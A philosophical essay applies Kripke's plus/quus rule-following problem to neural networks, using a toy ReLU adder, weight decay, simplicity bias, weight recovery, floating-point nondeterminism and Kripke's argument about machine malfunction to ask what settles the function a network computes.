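Kripke and Wright object to appeals to simplicity because, they argue, speakers don't infer what they mean. Someone who answers "125" to "68 + 57" doesn't survey their past sums and conclude that addition explains them best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same objection applies to Lewis, since nobody works out what they mean from facts about naturalness either.

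Lewis could reply that what makes a claim true need not be anyone's evidence for it. People could tell that water was boiling long before they knew about vapour pressure, but they could see the bubbles, and speakers have no similar way of detecting naturalness. The encyclopedia adds that our opinions about the objective structure of the world carry no special authority, whereas our opinions about what we mean normally do. A partial answer is that when a speaker says "By '+' I mean addition", naturalness also helps to settle which function "addition" refers to, so the sentence is true whichever function that is. This preserves the speaker's authority, but it would do so equally well if quus were the more natural function.

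Boghossian's objection is that naturalness may not apply to arithmetic at all. He sees no obvious notion of it that covers both properties that figure in similarity and scientific laws, such as charge, and functions on numbers. One might count disjunctions, as Lewis does, but the count depends on the starting vocabulary. Let "qlus" be the function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and the sum otherwise. For someone who starts with plus, quus is the disjunctive function:

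x quus y = x plus y, if both are below 57; otherwise 5

For someone who starts with quus and qlus, plus is disjunctive:

x plus y = x quus y, if both are below 57; otherwise x qlus y

Lewis recognized the general problem that one can state any theory, however complicated, in a single short axiom by inventing a predicate that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. His remedy is to compare theories only when their basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties. Physics may supply a list of those properties, but not a list of perfectly natural functions on whole numbers. Nearly every mathematician would choose plus over quus as a basic operation, and for good reasons, since plus appears in more theorems and proofs about it are shorter. But these reasons concern what is useful to mathematicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*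 reports that some philosophers think all talk of naturalness projects human concerns onto the world in this way.

### Shaw's appeal to regularity

James Shaw tries to keep Lewis's answer without the metaphysics. In *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023) he claims that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of the uses of "+" that clearly count as good. He intends "regular" in its everyday sense, in which a schoolchild can see that 2, 4, 6, 8 continues more regularly with 10 than with 13. Boghossian's objection is then much weaker, because people apply the everyday word to wallpaper and number series alike. Shaw also denies that his explanation presupposes meaning, because the tides would follow more or less regular patterns even if no people had ever existed. In his summary for *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025),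 he claims only that this reply stands a chance against the metaphysical side of the scepticism, where that depends on our being finite.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what the regular continuation continues. A speaker's past use of "+" consists of sounds and marks. Treating it as the beginning of the addition function assumes that the marks already stand for part of a function, such as the sums of numbers below 57. But the sceptic was asking how marks come to stand for any function.

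Oskari Kuusela, another contributor to the symposium, thinks that "same" and "regular" presuppose rules. He recalls Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds 2 correctly up to 1000, continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Telling the pupil that he isn't would be useless, because what counts as the same depends on which rule he is following. But Shaw doesn't need to convince the pupil, since he is trying to explain what makes a continuation correct, not how to teach it. His harder problem is that the sceptic can reinterpret "regular" as easily as "count". He could answer that regularity itself selects addition, whatever we mean by the word. Lewis answered Hilary Putnam in the same way when Putnam argued that any further constraint on interpretation would be more theory to interpret. But if regularity selects functions independently of how anyone uses "regular",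 it looks very much like the metaphysics Shaw hoped to avoid.

### Why the training data never move c

Philosophers disagree about whether a preference for simple functions has any bearing on what a speaker means by "+". But when a network is trained, some preference certainly has an effect, because training on finitely many examples has to end with one setting of the weights. Computer scientists call whatever produces that setting the network's inductive bias.

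The small network N_c(x, y) = x + y − c · max(0, x + y − 112) shows how this can happen. Suppose that training adjusts only c, on the 3,249 pairs of numbers below 57. Changing c by a small amount changes the output by −max(0, x + y − 112) times that amount. The derivative of the squared error on one pair is therefore

2 · (N_c(x, y) − label) · (−max(0, x + y − 112))

The last factor is 0 for every training pair because no training sum exceeds 112, so a gradient step does not change c. This would be true even if the training labels were wrong. If c starts at 0.3, it will still be 0.3 after a million steps. The network will give every small sum correctly, but for 68 + 57 it will output 125 − 0.3 × 13 = 121.1, which fits neither addition nor the saturating function.

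Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is half of λc², where λ is a small positive number, its derivative is λc. With a step size of η, each step then gives

new c = c − η · (0 + λc) = (1 − ηλ) · c

The zero is the data's contribution. If ηλ is 0.01, c shrinks by one per cent at every step. Starting from 0.3, it falls to about 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.002 after 500. The network's output for 68 + 57 rises from 121.1 to about 123.6 and then to 124.97, and approaches 125 as training continues. An observer might well say that the network had found the simplest function that fits the data.

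Now suppose that another developer writes c as 1 − d, and trains d instead. The formula becomes

N(x, y) = min(x + y, 112) + d · max(0, x + y − 112)

so the network computes a capped sum and adds back d times whatever the cap removed. This is a natural design for an engineer who has a capped adder and wants to train a correction to it. Every function available with c is available with d. The data still have no effect on the adjustable weight, and c = 0.3 corresponds to d = 0.7, so training can begin from exactly the same function. But weight decay now shrinks d. After 500 steps d is about 0.005 and the output for 68 + 57 is about 112.06. Training approaches the saturating network.

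| | First developer (adjusts c) | Second developer (adjusts d) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | c = 0.3 | d = 0.7 |
| Output for 68 + 57 at the start | 121.1 | 121.1 |
| Output after 500 steps | 124.97 | 112.06 |
| Output approached in the end | 125 | 112 |

The two runs use the same examples, penalty and step size, and differ only in how the developer wrote down the family of functions. In one notation the adding network has the smaller weight, and in the other the saturating network does, so a small weight is not a feature of either function. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the general point that a hypothesis can be short in one description and long in another, so the choice of description is part of the inductive bias. The number of adjustable parameters isn't a reliable measure of simplicity either. The curves sin(αx) have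 only one, α, but for any n there are n points that these curves can sort into two classes in every possible way.

A function's simplicity can be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, but how this measure ranks plus, quus and the saturating function depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes the lengths by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the function. That amount hardly matters for very complicated functions, but these three all have short programs, so a suitable choice of language can reverse their order.

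The preference is still real in a particular network, despite this relativity. The first developer did write c, and anyone can check this in the code. Lewis had to find a privileged vocabulary for all of thought, but we need only the developer's notation to predict where training will end up.

### Simplicity bias in larger networks

Nobody can carry out this calculation by hand for a network with billions of weights, so researchers use experiments to study which functions it tends to learn. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to learn. The same networks, trained on the true labels, did well on new images. So these networks can represent an enormous variety of functions, including useless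 ones, and limits on what they can represent don't explain their good performance. Switching off weight decay and similar techniques made the performance only slightly worse, which suggests that the tendency to learn functions that work on new images also has other sources.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses "simplicity bias" for the tendency of networks towards simple functions even before training. Mingard and colleagues tested for this bias in a 2025 study, summarised in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). They found that when a network's weights are random, the probability that it computes a particular function falls roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises. If every function were equally likely, nearly all the networks would compute complicated ones, because complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. When the researchers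 moved the networks towards what they call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs tend to grow from layer to layer, the bias weakened and the networks generalised less well.

The second part of this design is more informative because performance changed when the experimenters changed the bias. Part of the explanation is redundancy. When a ReLU unit never switches on, its output weight makes no difference, so a function that needs few active units corresponds to many settings of the weights. But nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experimenters must use substitutes. The frequencies also depend on how they draw the weights. In the small example, drawing c at random from values near 0 would make near-addition common, and drawing d the same way would make near-saturation common.

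The bias toward simplicity is also not useful for every task. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, also writing in 2025, who trace the bias to the ReLU function and find that it suits image classification very well but other tasks, such as learning from tables of data, less well.

### No free lunch

A bias helps with some tasks and hurts with others because, by the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, no learning method is better than another on average across all possible tasks. Suppose that three inputs are unseen and the right label for each is either 0 or 1. There are eight ways to fill in the labels, all compatible with the training data. Any set of three predictions has all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three, and none right in one, which averages to one and a half out of three. A careful method, a coin toss and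 a method that always predicts the opposite of the careful one therefore all get the same average.

The theorem implies that a method's success on unseen inputs depends on whether its bias matches the task, which the training data alone can't guarantee. Learning is still possible, because nobody needs a method that works equally often in all eight cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues state a related result for methods that sort inputs into classes. For any such method, there is a source of data from which it will, with high probability, learn to classify badly.

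Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of when learning works, offers guarantees that hold for every source of data. If a method chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions, then with enough examples its error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data from the same source. These guarantees don't cover 68 + 57 if the source produces only pairs of numbers below 57. The adding and saturating networks then both have zero error on every pair it produces, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

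Even for new data from the same source, Sterkenburg and colleagues find a gap in recent explanations of why large networks generalise. The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, meaning its limited ability to fit arbitrary data. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects, and they know of no comparable theorem for that. They suspect that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like ordinary scientific good sense. Defending the assumption for particular kinds of data is more promising than claiming that the world in general is simple, which is hard to believe. Batterman and Woodward, for instance, argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. For sums, the local assumption would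 be that whoever wrote the labels was adding. This is usually true, but it is a fact about that person, and weight decay would have shrunk c in the same way if they had been quadding.

### Symmetries that settle longer inputs

One can require a function to have a certain symmetry, instead of preferring simple functions, and ask how many continuations remain. *Filter Equivariant Functions* does this for functions that turn one list into another. Filtering a list means keeping only the items that pass some test, such as being even. A function is filter equivariant if, for every test, filtering the list and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then filtering.

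Reversing a list has this symmetry. If we keep the even numbers in [1, 2, 3, 4] and then reverse the result, we get [4, 2], and we get the same list if we reverse first. A function that outputs the first item once, the second twice and the third three times doesn't have this symmetry. It turns [3, 7, 5] into [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5], and removing the 3 then leaves [7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. But if we remove the 3 first, the 7 moves into first place and the result is [7, 5, 5].

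The main theorem is that the output of a filter equivariant function on any list with three or more distinct values follows from its outputs on the sublists that keep just two of those values. Suppose that we want the output for [3, 2, 1, 2] and know these three:

- [2, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 2]
- [3, 2, 2] gives [2, 2, 3]
- [3, 1] gives [1, 3]

The number 1 comes first in both outputs that contain it, so it must come first in the answer. If we cross out the 1, the number 2 comes first in both outputs that contain it, so it comes next. Repeating the step gives [1, 2, 2, 3], the only answer compatible with the symmetry.

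The sublists contain only two distinct values, but they can be long, since a list of a million items may contain only 2s and 3s. To make the function's behavior on short lists determine its behavior on long ones, the paper adds a further symmetry, map equivariance, under which replacing the items according to any fixed scheme doesn't change how the function arranges them. A single example with two different items is then enough. If [2, 3] becomes [3, 2], then [2, 4, 3] must become [3, 4, 2], which rules out a quus-like function that reverses pairs but leaves triples alone.

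One example can determine infinitely many answers almost entirely because of the assumptions. The only functions that have both symmetries and keep the length of every list unchanged are reversing the list and leaving it as it is, so the example only has to distinguish between these two. The paper also notes that column addition falls outside this framework, because a carried digit makes each column depend on its neighbour.

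A comparable assumption for addition is that raising either number by 1 always raises the answer by 1. Given this assumption, the single example 0 + 0 = 0 determines every sum, including 68 + 57. Quus breaks the assumption when a number goes from 56 to 57, and the saturating function breaks it when the sum passes 112. But examples that only add numbers below 57 cannot show that the assumption holds for larger numbers, and someone who thinks the speaker meant quus will reject it for just those cases. *Filter Equivariant Functions* acknowledges that its symmetries may be open to the same sceptical regress.

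An engineer can use a symmetry without refuting the sceptic. If she builds it into a network's design, the network has it for every input it can process, which explains its answers on long inputs more securely than a tendency observed in training could. She still needs a further reason to want that symmetry. She has one for a program that reverses lists, but in a program that brightens pixels, it would be a fault if raising an input by 1 always raised the output by 1.

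### Explaining an answer and justifying it

The two developers who wrote c and d can each fully explain what their network does with 68 + 57 by pointing to the starting weight, the zero gradient from the data, and the steady effect of weight decay. The explanations are equally good, but one accounts for the answer 125 and the other for 112. If explaining how training reached a function were enough to justify it, both answers would be right. The first developer may say that her way of writing the network is better because it leads to sums. That is a sensible reason for choosing c, but she can give it only because she already wants sums.

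Experience can also justify trust in a bias. If networks of a certain design have repeatedly given correct sums for numbers larger than any in their training data, we have good evidence that the next one will too. This is an ordinary inductive argument about what the network will do, which is Hume's kind of question. But to collect the evidence, someone had to use an addition table to mark the earlier answers as correct.

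Lewis's account seems more promising, since it makes naturalness part of what determines the right function. It is doubtful that the account applies to something that may have no beliefs or desires, but even if it does, it helps less here than with Kripke's speaker. Naturalness favors addition when addition and its rival fit equally well in other respects. The speaker's dispositions fit both functions equally well at inaccessible numbers, but a network that outputs 112 for 68 + 57 fits the rival better. Interpreting this network as adding would require counting the 112 as a mistake, and the history of how c came to be 1 gives no reason to do that.

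## What a network's weights settle

Anyone who finds c = 1 in a network's file can work out that the network will return 112 for 500 + 500, even if nobody has run it on that sum. This takes one line of arithmetic, whereas predicting a speaker's answer to a new sum required disputed assumptions about normal or ideal conditions.

### Outputs nobody has run

Four things together determine a network's output on any input it can take in: the architecture, the weights, the number format and the decoding rule. A defender of networks can build a strong reply to the sceptic on this fact. The number format is how the computer stores numbers, and it limits how many digits are kept at each step. The decoding rule matters for language models. As Budding describes, such a model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and repeats the step to produce longer text. (Strictly,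 it works with tokens, which can be words or parts of words.) The decoding rule picks a token using these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable one.

The sceptic's method was to find a function that fitted all the facts but differed from addition on a new case. Quus fits the adding network's record on small sums, but it does not fit the network itself, because the calculation with c = 0 gives 125 for 68 + 57, not 5. The sceptic may reply that the "+" in N_c stands for quus, much as he reinterpreted "count". That objection would be good if the formula were an instruction that someone had to understand, but a computer running the network is a physical mechanism, and its circuits will end up in the same state whatever anyone takes the plus sign to mean. The file alone would not answer the sceptic, since it is only a string of marks until a machine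 runs it.

Kripke considered machines and objected that any real one is finite and can break down. The possibility of breakdown matters mainly for what counts as a mistake, but finiteness is a problem even for a network that never breaks down.

### One query and what it takes for granted

Someone who knows that a network belongs to the family N_c can work out its answer to every other sum from its answer to 68 + 57, without opening the file. For 68 + 57 the formula gives 125 − 13c, so c is 1 if the network returns 112 and 0.3 if it returns 121.1. For 500 + 500 the formula gives 1,000 − 888c, so the tester can predict 112 in the first case and 733.6 in the second.

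This looks like just the kind of inference that the sceptic said was impossible, from a finite record to cases nobody has tried. But it depends on knowing that the network is one of the N_c. Consider a network outside the family, with three ReLU units:

M(x, y) = x + y − max(0, x − 56) − max(0, y − 56)

The network M caps each number at 56 before adding, so it gives the right sum for every pair of numbers below 57. For 68 + 57 it returns 125 − 12 − 1 = 112, as the saturating network does. A tester who assumed that M belonged to the family would conclude that c was 1 and predict 105 for 100 + 5, but M returns 61. The two networks therefore compute different functions, although they agree on 68 + 57 and on all 3,249 pairs of numbers below 57.

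One query fixes c because the network's designer has already restricted the possibilities to a family in which only c varies, just as one point fixes a line known to be straight and to pass through the origin. We have no comparable family for a human speaker. If neuroscientists discovered that every human adder ran on one of a small family of mechanisms, we might learn as much about a speaker from a few well-chosen sums as we learn about N_c from 68 + 57. That discovery would be about how speakers are built, and no list of their answers could replace it.

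### Recovering the weights from behaviour

Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that a tester with much less background knowledge can often recover the layout and weights of an unknown ReLU network just by choosing inputs and observing the outputs.

Rolnick and Körding look for places where the output bends. If we start the saturating network at 0 + 0 and repeatedly raise both numbers by 1, the output rises by 2 at each step until both numbers reach 56, then stays flat. The bend shows that a unit has switched on. If we repeat this along other paths, all the bends lie on the line x + y = 112. The position of that line gives the unit's input weights and bias, up to a common factor, and the change in slope gives c. In a deeper network, a first-layer unit has a straight boundary like this one, while a later unit's boundary bends where it crosses the boundaries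 of earlier units. They use these crossings to work out which layer each unit belongs to and how strongly it responds to units in the layer before.

The method was tested on untrained and trained networks, including some trained on images of handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with up to four layers. It sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights in second layers. This was partly unavoidable, because if one unit is always off when the next one is on, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't change any output.

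Even a perfect method can't recover the weights exactly as they stand in the file. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, changes no output. Nor does doubling a unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weight. In N_c, for example,

c · max(0, x + y − 112) = (c/2) · max(0, 2x + 2y − 224)

for every x and y. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries, and have asked whether there are any others. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, considered networks whose layers never get wider from one to the next. For each such architecture they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, provided that we compare it only with networks of the same architecture and set aside degenerate cases. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*,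 removed the restriction on shape, so that two inputs and two units in each hidden layer are enough. They also no longer needed to set aside the degenerate cases. It follows from their result that one degree of freedom disappears for each hidden unit. A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output has nine adjustable numbers, if we count a constant added at the end, so small changes to them can alter its function in at most seven independent ways.

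These theorems show only that every such architecture has some weights that its function determines. The adding network's function does not determine all of its weights. Because c is 0, the second unit contributes nothing, so its input weights and bias could be any numbers. Removing that unit would fix this, but Grillo and Montúfar also found ranges of weights that the function leaves undetermined even though no unit can be removed.

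Networks of different depth can also compute the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give this example:

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The left side needs two layers of units and the right side only one, but both return 0.3 when x is 0.3 and 1 when x is 5. Zhang and Bölcskei translate ReLU networks into a logic in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. They show that, again apart from degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function on inputs from 0 to 1 if and only if the axioms of the logic can turn one into the other. The logic's version of "or" is min(1, x + y), which is the saturating network's function with 1 in place of 112.

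None of this redundancy helps the sceptic. Many settings of the weights can give one function, but each setting still gives only one.

The recovery theorems do not, however, refute the claim that a finite record leaves new cases open. Phuong and Lampert assume that two networks agree at every point in some region, including all the fractions. A record of whole-number sums never satisfies this assumption. Someone could add to the adding network three units whose contributions cancel except when the sum lies between 112.2 and 112.8, and no whole-number sum would reveal them. Rolnick and Körding need only finitely many queries, but they must be free to choose them, and random noise in the answers defeats their method. They also assume that they are testing a ReLU network. The sceptic could grant them unlimited queries and still ask what justifies that assumption. For a network, it can be justified,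 because someone built the network and kept the file that specifies it.

### The numbers a network can take

If a language model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and its context window holds L of them, the number of possible inputs is at most

32,000 + 32,000² + … + 32,000^L

The set of admissible inputs is enormous but finite. Two numbers that together overflow the window are not an admissible input, so the weights determine no output for them, and no network embodies addition on all whole numbers. The weights determine a finite table, which is the same whether we describe the model as adding or as computing a version of quus that differs from addition only outside the window. This is the finitude problem again, though the network's limit is sharper than any speaker's.

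The formula for N_c has no upper limit, but any computer that runs it has to round. Many language models run in a format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. So the adding network, run in bfloat16, returns 256 for 256 + 1. In float16, another common format, the first such error comes at 2,048 + 1. The weight c is 0 in both cases, so the weights don't determine the function until we specify the format.

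To say that the network really computes addition and that the rounding is a blemish is to judge the machine by the formula instead of by what it does, though its designer may think of it this way. Imagining the same network running with unlimited digits doesn't rescue the claim, because that would be a different machine, just as the speaker with a brain the size of the universe was a different speaker.

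### When the same prompt gets different answers

Developers often don't want the most probable token every time, so they have the program sample, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Given 68 + 57, a model might then answer 125 nine times in ten and 115 the tenth time. The weights determine only these probabilities, unless we count the program's random numbers as part of the input.

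Greedy decoding removes this source of variation, but outputs can still vary because rounding makes the order of additions matter. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, because each 1 is rounded away, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. A server usually processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds terms. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. According to an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), this is the main reason online models answer the same prompt differently at different times.

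Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same sequences of text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, first alone and then in batches of 32, and compared the model's top choice of next token at 32,640 points. In float16 the choice changed at 62 points (0.19 per cent), all of them where the scores of the two leading tokens were within 0.05 of each other. Running the sequences alone a second time changed nothing. In a comparison of formats, bfloat16 produced 320 changes and the more precise float32 produced none.

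The effect also depended on the length of the text. In bfloat16, batching did not change the gap between the leading scores for sequences of 512 tokens at any batch size tested, but with 384 tokens and a batch of 8, it changed that gap at more than half the points. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would have concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable.

Changing the number format has a larger effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six language models in both bfloat16 and float16, with the same prompts and greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the task, between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different text. A single changed token is often enough to change what follows, because the model chooses each later token based on the text so far. For Qwen2.5-3B, changing the format turned a right final answer into a wrong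 one, or the reverse, on 19 per cent of school mathematics problems. When a version of the same model wrote short programs, only 26 per cent were identical in the two formats, but nearly 98 per cent had the same result when run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also vary with the type and number of chips, but reported almost no variation in float32.

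These measurements weaken the claim that a file of weights determines the answer to a prompt, because the answer can also depend on conditions outside the file, including how many other users sent requests at the same moment. They do not directly support the sceptic, though. Within one format, and with everything else held fixed, Du and colleagues got exactly the same output on every run. Each difference has an ordinary physical cause, and someone who knew the format, the chip and the batch could have predicted it.

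If one file of weights gives different answers in bfloat16 and float16, which answer belongs to the function that the model computes? A similar question arises about the speaker who would say 125 when sober and 5 on LSD. Du and colleagues use float32 as a reference, which is sensible if the aim is to stay close to exact arithmetic, but nothing in the weights makes that the aim. The choice will seldom matter for a sum on which the model scores one answer far above the others, because small rounding differences change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied.

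### High voltage and low voltage

Even with everything specified, the machine produces a physical state, which is a number only under some reading. The eight bits 01111101 stand for 125 in ordinary binary notation, but for a closing curly bracket in ASCII, the standard code for text characters.

The difficulty is clearest in a single logic gate. Suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

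| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

A certain logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage means 1 and low voltage means 0, it is an AND-gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the meanings are swapped, the same gate is an OR-gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. A complete physical description of the gate fits both readings equally well. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation.

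*Why we view the brain as a computer* (Shagrir 2006) gives a subtler example, in which a higher voltage counts as 1 on both readings. An imagined brain cell has two input channels, one for brown things and one for cows. Each channel carries more than 50 millivolts when such a thing is in view and less otherwise. The cell emits more than 50 millivolts when both inputs exceed 50, less than 25 when both are below 25, and between 25 and 50 otherwise. The same electrical activity makes the cell both an AND-gate, if we count only voltages above 50 as 1, and an OR-gate, if we count all voltages above 25 as 1.

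Neuroscientists would nevertheless say that the cell computes AND, because that explains how it detects brown cows. Shagrir concludes that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. He does not think every detail of the content matters, since the cell would still be an AND-gate if it responded to black dogs. If he is right, explaining what a network's outputs mean by first establishing what it computes is circular, because what it computes already depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir accepts this consequence for theories of meaning in general.

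However, a reading cannot make a network compute just any function. If we read every output of the adding network from 112 upwards as 112, it computes the saturating function. But no fixed reading of its outputs turns the saturating network into an adder. It returns 112 for both 57 + 56 and 500 + 500, so "112" would have to mean both 113 and 1,000. Similarly, if we read the adding network's inputs as usual, no fixed reading of its outputs makes it compute quus. It returns 105 for both 50 + 55 and 100 + 5, whereas quus gives 105 for the first pair and 5 for the second. The sceptic can avoid this problem by letting the meaning of "105" depend on the inputs. But whoever applied that reading would be doing part of the computing, so it would be odd to credit the result to the network.

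Another reply to Shagrir appeals to what a device is connected to. Shagrir considers theories that classify computations by distant causes and effects as well as by what happens inside the device. He doubts that such a theory will succeed without mentioning content, but he admits that he cannot rule it out and leaves his reasons for another occasion. The proposal seems to work well for his example. If the difference between 20 and 40 millivolts corresponds to nothing in the animal's surroundings and doesn't affect what the animal does, that is a reason to draw the line at 50, and it doesn't mention content.

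It also makes the simpler gate less puzzling. Suppose the gate controls a bank vault, where turning a key sends a high voltage and a high output opens the door. The door then opens only if both keys are turned. One can relabel the voltages and call the gate an OR-gate, but this only redescribes the same vault, whose door stays shut if either key is unturned.

The surroundings help less with numbers. In a shop till, the bits 01111101 make the printer produce "125", and the customer hands over $125, so nobody would read the bits as a curly bracket. But the printed numeral is linked to the number 125 only through the people who use the till, and Kripke began by asking what people mean by such numerals. The meaning of a network's numerals therefore seems no less settled than the meaning of a speaker's, but the weights have not settled it any further.

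### Identical weights, different verdicts

Given the rest of the specification, the weights settle what a network will output on any admissible unseen input, as long as we describe the output as a token or a pattern of bits. A record of past behaviour is not enough on its own. The single query to N_c seemed to be enough only because we already knew how the network was built.

The weights don't settle which output a network ought to give. Two engineers could have networks with identical weights that output 112 for 68 + 57. The engineer who wanted sums would call this an error, but the one who wanted addition capped at 112 would not.

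## What makes a network's output a mistake

Engineers rarely worry about what a machine ought to do, because somebody built it to do something in particular. Kripke thought this had misled philosophers. In 1984 he lectured in Austria on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. A step in a program is similar, since gears can carry it out in one machine and electric pulses in another. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes the lecture from a transcript. Kripke spoke for himself in the lecture, whereas he had kept his distance from the argument in his book on Wittgenstein.

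### Machines that add and machines that multiply

Functionalists who compare the brain to a computer have to explain what would make one of the brain's programs a program for multiplying. Kripke objected to the obvious answer, that it gives the product of any two numbers. He argued that because a brain has limited storage, it should be compared to a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and it can add any two numbers but not multiply them.

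An automaton with two states can add if it reads both numbers a column at a time from the right and writes one digit for each column. It is in one state when there is a 1 to carry and in the other when there isn't. For 68 + 57, it reads 8 and 7, writes 5 and enters the carrying state. It then reads 6 and 5, writes 2 and stays in that state, then reads two blanks and writes 1. The numbers can be any length, because the machine only has to store the carry from one column to the next. Warren's composite disposition to add relies on the same fact about columns, and there is no equally simple counterpart to it for multiplying in one's head.

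Multiplication is different. Suppose a machine with 100 states, reading and writing in the same way, has to multiply 10¹⁰¹ by itself. The answer is 1 followed by 202 zeros. After the machine has read the leading 1 of each number, it has nothing left to read, but it must still write 100 zeros and then a 1. Its input is now the same at every step, so its next state depends only on its present state. Within 100 steps it must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself. If it writes the 100 zeros correctly, it will therefore go on writing zeros forever and never write the final 1. A machine with more states fails in the same way on larger numbers.

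A functionalist might appeal instead to Turing machines, which have unlimited storage. But a Turing machine is an abstract object, and Kripke preferred to call it a Turing program. Any physical thing that runs the program has limited storage, goes wrong now and then, and eventually breaks down. Its outputs will therefore fit other functions as well as multiplication. One of these is nultiplication:

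x nultiplied by y = x × y, if both are less than N
x nultiplied by y = 0, otherwise

Here N is a power of 10 safely larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No person or machine will ever receive a problem on which the two functions differ, so we can ask what makes that person or machine a multiplier rather than a nultiplier.

### Malfunction

The functionalist will probably answer that the machine would give the product if nothing went wrong. Kripke replies that malfunctioning, unlike mass or temperature, is not a physical property of an object. Burgess regards this reply as the most important point in the lecture. An object malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and about four hundred years ago physicists stopped explaining things by what they are supposed to do. Whether an object is malfunctioning *considered as an implementation of a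 certain program* may well be a physical matter, but then we need to know which program to consider.

Suppose an electrical adding machine has a weak joint that parts whenever the total passes 112, so that the display sticks at 112. The machine malfunctions at 113 if we treat it as an adder, but it works properly if we treat it as a device for capped addition, with the joint imposing the cap. Soldering the joint would therefore repair the adder but ruin the capped device. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2011) describes the resulting circularity. To work out which function a machine computes, we have to set its breakdowns aside, which we can do only if we already know the function.

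We seldom notice this because we usually know who designed a machine and why. It would be more obvious if the machine had, in Kripke's phrase, just fallen from the sky. Nobody designed the brain, unless a god did, and functionalists generally don't want to rely on one. Burgess traces the confusion to the word "function", which can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. The Jarvik artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor intended it to. A natural heart also pumps blood, but Burgess denies that it is *for* anything if natural selection produced it.

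This argument differs from Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam was wrong. One can agree with Chalmers that there are real limits on which programs an object runs and still not know whether the joint separating is a step in the adding machine's program or an interruption of it.

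Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that we can escape the circle with only "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the usual account of physical computation. We could avoid circularity by describing normal operation in purely physical terms, such as limits on temperature and voltage, and then asking what the machine would do under those conditions. Such a description need not mention any function. But the machine is an adder if the description requires the joint to stay closed, and a capped adder if it allows the joint to part. Both descriptions are physical, so Guardo's question about privilege arises again. The approach may still be good enough for most real machines, in which no single joint makes such a clear difference.

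Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends Kripke's argument to computers in general. He thinks it threatens the standard view that computers are physical machines for performing physical computations, and that unless someone solves the problem we may never know what computers are. This seems too pessimistic. Whether a bridge is wide enough depends on the traffic it has to carry, but engineers still know what bridges are. Similarly, if a machine works or fails only relative to a design, anyone who has the design can find out whether it works. Buechner's more useful question, which he raises in a note and leaves open, is which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes.

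### A program nobody wrote

People wrote the code that trains the network and the code that runs it. The saturating network works perfectly as an implementation of N_c with c = 1 when it returns 112 for 68 + 57. If it returned 125, a technician should suspect a faulty chip. Someone who calls 112 a mistake must therefore be treating the machine as an implementation of addition, but nobody wrote a program for addition into it.

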